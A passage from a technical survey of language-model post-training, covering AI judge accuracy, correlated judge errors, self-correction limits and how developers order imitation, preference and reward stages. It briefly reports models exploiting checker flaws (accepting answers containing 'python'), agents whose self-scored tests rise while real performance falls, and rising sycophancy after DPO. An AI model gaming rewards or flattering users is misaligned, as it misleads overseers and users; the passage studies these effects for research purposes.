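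The same increase in accuracy brings a smaller proportional gain in information when the judge is already good. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% multiplies the information by 2.8, and raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies it by only 1.3. At the speeds of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators, writing a critique and then choosing takes about four times as long as choosing alone. A human critique would therefore be worth the time if it raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, but not from 75% to 90%. As a rough rule, critiques are worth adding once the model's answers have become so hard to judge that verdicts are close to chance.

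A judge's verdicts can also be less accurate than chance. A judge who is right 40% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 60% of the time, but only to a learner that knows to reverse the verdicts. Ordinary preference optimization doesn't reverse them, so it would train the model to favor the worse answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this effect for GRPO with a checker that accepts or rejects single answers. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $u$ is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then in their simplified model

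$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate and $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. When $J$ is positive, errors decline, and random mistakes by the checker mainly slow the process. When $J$ is zero, nothing improves on average, and when it is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programs, with artificial errors in the reward, showed the same change of direction at $J=0$.

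If a critic raises the chance of rejecting a wrong answer by $c$ and the chance of rejecting a good answer by $w$, then $J$ changes by $c-w$. As measured by $J$, the critic therefore strengthens the training signal when $c>w$, however many of the answers are flawed. Reducing the judge's total mistakes requires a stricter condition when most answers are good, so a critic can increase those mistakes and still improve the signal.

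*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) analyses a system that uses both comparisons and written comments to learn which language model a user prefers. Informative comments lower the bound on the system's losses, but misleading ones can raise it. The analysis doesn't predict which kind a critic will write.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

A model can learn much more from one judge than from another, even if both are right 60% of the time. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps if its mistakes are random on every question, but not if it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest.

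Panels of AI judges fall somewhere between these extremes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $n$ judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. However many judges the panel has, this can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$. With 21 combinations of model and prompt and a correlation of 0.36, the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a value of 2.18 for nine judges, all of which were wrong together on 5% of the questions.

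Using a critic from another model family may help a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. A critique adds most when it reveals something all the judges would have missed, which is less likely if the critic makes the same mistakes.

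Systematic errors become worse when a model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Not every systematic error leads to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on incomplete software tests did not make wrongly accepted programs more common.

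One study in the review nearly establishes an accuracy threshold for judges. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the judges' errors had been random and evenly balanced, 81% accuracy would have given a $J$ of about 0.6, and the model should have improved. So accuracy alone can't show when an AI judge is safe to use. Gupta and Joshi conclude that there is still no theory of exploitable errors like the one for random errors.

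### Can a model judge better than it can answer?

A developer who wants a model to criticize itself needs it to recognize mistakes that it still makes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability by having a model score its own answers and keeping only the ones it rates well. If $U(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers and $U(f_g)$ is the average after model $g$ has filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

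$$\text{gap}(f,g) = U(f_g)-U(f).$$

When a model judges its own answers, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 40% of its answers are correct and 46% of those it keeps are correct, the gap is six percentage points. The model can then learn from the answers it kept.

The experiments used base models with up to 72 billion parameters. In mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost every scoring method, even though they solved some problems. Larger models did better when they wrote a justification before the score than when they only labelled an answer correct or incorrect. With the scoring method that gave the most consistent results, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute.

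But the gap depended on the task as well as the model's size. On trivia, every gap was below one percentage point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of questions correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters improved much; one went from 9% to 26% correct. Checking a sudoku is in principle much easier than solving one, but most of the models didn't benefit from this.

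For a fixed judge, the gap shrinks as the answering model improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect. When models repeatedly trained on the answers they had approved, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds. Pass@k also fell for large $k$, so the models were losing some of their rarer correct solutions.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracked the gap between recognizing and producing a correct answer during SFT. Eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters were taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. At first the models could do neither, then they learned to recognize a correct answer, and with enough training most could also produce one. Self-judgment can help in the period when a model recognizes correct answers it can't yet produce, but the training loss fell smoothly throughout and didn't show when that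 period occurred.

Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the lack of a gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer for the model to recognize, while the trivia test relied on answers the model had produced itself, so the model couldn't select a correct answer it had never generated. When Davidson and colleagues later changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so a model checking its own answers could approve outdated facts.

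### A measurable ceiling for self-correction

The generation-verification gap is measurable on problems with known answers, but it tests whether a model can select good answers, not whether it can repair bad ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, offer a more direct test. Let $K$ be the chance that a model keeps a correct answer correct when it reconsiders, and $F$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. If its accuracy is $A_t$ after $t$ rounds, then

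$$A_{t+1} = A_tK+(1-A_t)F, \qquad A_\infty = \frac{F}{1-K+F}.$$

Repeated self-correction moves accuracy towards the ceiling $A_\infty$, whether the model starts below it or above it. With $K=95\%$ and $F=20\%$, the ceiling is 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round, but a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. As with a critic helping a judge, the harm to good answers matters more when mistakes are rare.

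One round of self-correction on problems with known answers is enough to estimate the ceiling. The predicted curves closely matched results from five rounds for eight models on eight sets of tasks. In related experiments in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), self-correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 2.7% but lowered the stronger GPT-4 Turbo's by 1.5%.

This is the closest thing to a measurable threshold for self-critique, but it applies to one model, task and prompt at a time. Yang and colleagues asked the models the question again without requiring a written critique, so a developer would need to remeasure $K$ and $F$ with critiques. Training can also change both numbers.

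Readiness for critique has to be measured because no single model size predicts it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model often changed correct answers to wrong ones, while models of 12 billion parameters or more made better use of feedback. It also cites successful self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. The measurement needs known answers rather than the model's own scores, because *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents' scores on their own tests could rise while their real performance fell.

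The ceiling describes repeated attempts at an answer, not the effect of training on those attempts. But above the ceiling, the revised answers are on average worse than the originals, so a developer should remove the wrong ones before using the rest as demonstrations.

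## How do developers order the stages in practice?

Developers of large models can't try many different times to switch stages, because one run of reward training can take two weeks or more. They usually publish a single order that worked, with a few tests of changes to it. Unlike the smaller experiments, their reports cover models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters that learn mathematics, coding, tool use and conversation together. Developers disagree about what should follow imitation.

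### Olmo 3 puts comparisons before checkable rewards

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe close to the traditional one for the Allen Institute for AI's reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models first imitated about 2.3 million examples, in two passes. They then learned by DPO from a pool of 200,000 comparisons, and finally trained with rewards on about 105,000 prompts. In this last stage, programs checked the answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following. For general conversation, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, but no written critique.

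The team moved on from imitation because further SFT on answers by the same Qwen3 model made Olmo 3 worse. Those answers were still useful in comparisons, so the team paired each one with an answer from a Qwen3 model of only 0.6 billion parameters and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer. Nobody judged the pairs individually. The method, called delta learning, is based on the assumption that a clear difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either answer is.

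The team also tested skipping the comparisons, and found that reward training improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This supports the traditional order, but the comparisons also added data from a stronger model. They helped when used before reward training, but they might have helped as much after it.

The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. The last column comes from continuing reward training from 750 steps to 2,300.

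| Test | Imitation | Comparisons | Reward training | Longer reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Chat (win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Comparisons improved coding more than reward training did, but reward training improved instruction following far more. Comparisons also raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and long reward training erased that entire gain, even though a judge was still rewarding good conversation. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically vary by about a point on this test, so the loss is too large to be noise.

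An unwanted habit from the comparison stage can be more durable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on a different set of comparisons. Nearly half of the pairs came from delta learning, and GPT-4.1 had judged a equal share. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reward training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, so the choice of pairs matters as well as the stage.

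### Nemotron 3 puts comparisons last

NVIDIA used the opposite order. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes imitation, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps that order but adds a separate stage of reinforcement learning for software engineering before RLHF. The stage is separate because attempts at software tasks take much longer to generate and would have delayed training on the faster tasks.

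NVIDIA has also stopped training skills one at a time. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), its earlier models had separate stages for different tasks, but Nemotron 3 trains on them simultaneously. The Nemotron 3 Super team says that training on the tasks together helps prevent the model from getting worse at one while it learns another.

Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 may use comparisons at different points in training because the comparisons serve different purposes. Olmo 3's pairs were meant to improve reasoning, which gives later reward training more to build on. NVIDIA uses RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. If reward training can weaken conversational improvements, as it did in Olmo 3, there is a good reason to make those improvements after reward training. This is an inference from two different models, and a proper test would train the same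 model in both orders.

### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Moonshot AI combined the two kinds of reward in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. As *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes, the model trained on checkable tasks and open-ended requests together after SFT. No program can check a short story, so the model ranked its own answers to such requests. Moonshot calls the model in this role a critic, although it delivers comparisons and so acts as a judge. The process works as follows:

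1. During SFT, include public and in-house preference data so that the model learns to compare answers as well as write them.
2. Have the model write several answers to an open-ended request.
3. Have the critic compare the answers in pairs, using written rubrics, and rank them. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to block ways of gaming the reward, and human annotators write others for particular situations.
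4. Use the resulting preferences as rewards to update the model.
5. Meanwhile, have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, and use those attempts and their results to keep training the critic.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but otherwise the critic weighs them against its own judgment. For each prompt $x$, the update takes $K$ answers $y_i$ and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

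Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the $K$ answers, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote them, and $\tau$ limits how far the model moves. An answer's term reaches zero once its probability has changed by a factor of $\exp((r-\bar r)/\tau)$. With $\tau=1$, an answer that scores half a point above average should become about 1.65 times as likely.

The fifth step updates the critic as the model improves, because a fixed critic would fall behind. Llama 2's team collected fresh comparisons every week for the same reason. Checkable problems also give the critic an external standard, and Moonshot argues that training the critic on them improves its judgment of open-ended answers.

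That last claim is the weakest part of the design. A critic can get better at spotting wrong calculations and still prefer long or flattering prose. Song, Zhang and colleagues found that models' ability to judge their own answers varied greatly between tasks, which is a reason to doubt that better judgment transfers easily. Kimi K2 scored 85% on creative writing, the highest of the seven models Moonshot compared, but that score is for the finished model, so we can't tell from it how much the updated critic contributed.

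Kimi K2's training also used rubrics before it used any rewards. When Moonshot generated demonstrations of tool use, it gave every task a rubric, and an AI judge kept only the attempts that satisfied it. Imitation continued during reward training, where Moonshot added a loss on hand-picked examples to the reward objective so that the model wouldn't forget them. Moonshot also applied the coverage idea by using the SFT model's pass@k to choose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard.

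*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger for a model with 688 billion parameters. The model's reward training has several stages but optimizes human preferences, instruction following, tool use and safety together.

### Specialists and on-policy distillation

Some developers go through the sequence more than once. DeepSeek alternated twice between imitation and rewards when training R1. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar sequence for Qwen3: imitation of long reasoning, checkable rewards, a "fusion" stage, and then more general reward training.

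In 2026, several developers began to train specialists separately and then combine them. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA starts with two rounds of SFT, the first on up to about 60 billion tokens, and then trains with checkable rewards. It next trains specialist teachers and repeatedly transfers their skills to one student model. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, follows a similar plan. Research notes on *Kimi K3* (2026) place SFT before the specialists and on-policy distillation after them. The paper describes reward training in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. An outside analysis, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, counts nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels.

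On-policy distillation is a form of imitation in which the student writes the text and the teacher marks it:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher for that kind of prompt reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

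For the token $y_t$, which follows the tokens $y_{<t}$, the signal is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the signal is about −2.3. If they agree, the signal is zero. Each token gets its own signal, so a thousand-token answer gives a thousand signals, while checking it against an answer key gives one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that the teacher doesn't have to generate any text and that the method needs no program to check the answer.

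This method is close to DAgger, except that a teacher model replaces the expert and evaluates each answer in one pass. It may also avoid the damage that Fu and colleagues found when they put ordinary SFT after reward training, because the student trains on its own text and the training signal disappears wherever its predictions already match the teacher's. Zhao and colleagues regard distillation as a way to preserve and transfer what a model learned in earlier stages, as well as to make models smaller.

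A developer that trains specialists does not have to switch stages at the same point for every skill. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model trained this way. Each 4-billion-parameter teacher went through SFT and then reward training in its own domain, and a 0.8-billion-parameter student then learned from all of them. Matching the teacher's probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position worked better overall than the token-by-token signal above, possibly because it gives a small student more information about the alternatives.

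Developers also have to decide when to stop distillation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others were still improving. The Super model was distilled in two stages on 128 machines, and the Lightning model was trained without distillation.

Ordinary SFT can also come last. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, applied it after reward training to models of 3.7, 7 and 375 billion parameters. The demonstrations came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for part of the training the team didn't remove incorrect ones. Fu and colleagues' model lost 12 points when trained in this order. A large set of demonstrations from much stronger models might add more than it destroys, but the team's choice of this order doesn't by itself show that it did.

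Developers have also moved demonstrations earlier, into the final phase of pretraining. *Olmo 3* reports a test on 100 billion tokens in which including instructions and worked reasoning in the mixture, without increasing its size, raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. In a separate test, the demonstrations included the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The base model kept producing those markers, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49% to zero. It scored 46% when ordinary text replaced the markers.

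| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Imitation, then checkable rewards and self-judged comparisons together |
| Olmo 3 | Imitation, comparisons, then checkable rewards and a judge's scores |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Imitation, rewards on many tasks, then comparisons |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Imitation, checkable rewards, software-engineering rewards, then comparisons |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Imitation, checkable rewards, then repeated distillation from specialists |
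| Kimi K3 | Imitation, nine specialists, then distillation |
| K2-Horizon (three sizes) | Reward training, then imitation |

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The companies with the strongest models disclose less. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic described Constitutional AI. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised finetuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in that order. All three accounts concern older models, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the companies still follow these orders, how they divide data and compute between stages today, or whether they have also turned to specialists and distillation.

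### Does cost decide the order?

Verma argues that developers usually start with imitation because it is stable and takes little compute, since every token of a demonstration provides a signal. Reward training is fragile and takes more compute, because the model has to write a whole answer before it gets a score. Developers should therefore do as much as possible with imitation and save reward training for what only it can do. By the same reasoning, Verma usually skips preference training when a program can check the answers.

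The evidence comes from Verma's own runs on a few GPUs, mostly starting from models that already followed instructions. One SFT run easily cut the loss from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. Two other runs failed in ways that could be mistaken for stable training. In the first attempt at reward training, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model couldn't yet produce an answer worth grading. In the other run, the training score held at about 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

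Time and compute demands look similar on a larger scale. For its 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to learn from them, and the learning machines spent 75% of their time waiting. Reward training for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, until better software cut it to six. To save time and compute, *Olmo 3* reused the smaller model's mixture of problems for the larger one. It ended the longest run when its compute ran out, before performance had fully levelled off.

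At the first switch, it is hard to separate a model's ability to learn from the compute that learning takes. Imitation that raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 20% cuts the average number of attempts per correct answer from 1,000 to 5. So when a developer says that a base model "can't" learn from rewards, this often means that it would need more compute than the developer is willing to use.

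But cost doesn't explain why a stage can do harm. Further imitation of Qwen3's answers made Olmo 3 worse, regardless of what the training cost. Developers following Verma's rule should therefore use the cheap stage only while it still improves the final model. Kang and colleagues showed that the score after SFT can keep rising even when more SFT no longer improves the final model.

Compute requirements also don't predict where developers put on-policy distillation. NVIDIA and Moonshot put it near the end because someone has to train the teachers first, although ordering stages from least to most compute would put it near the beginning. Verma cites the Qwen team's finding that it reached a high mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute of reward training. The saving is largest for a developer who already has a good teacher, because other developers must still use reward training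 to produce specialist teachers.
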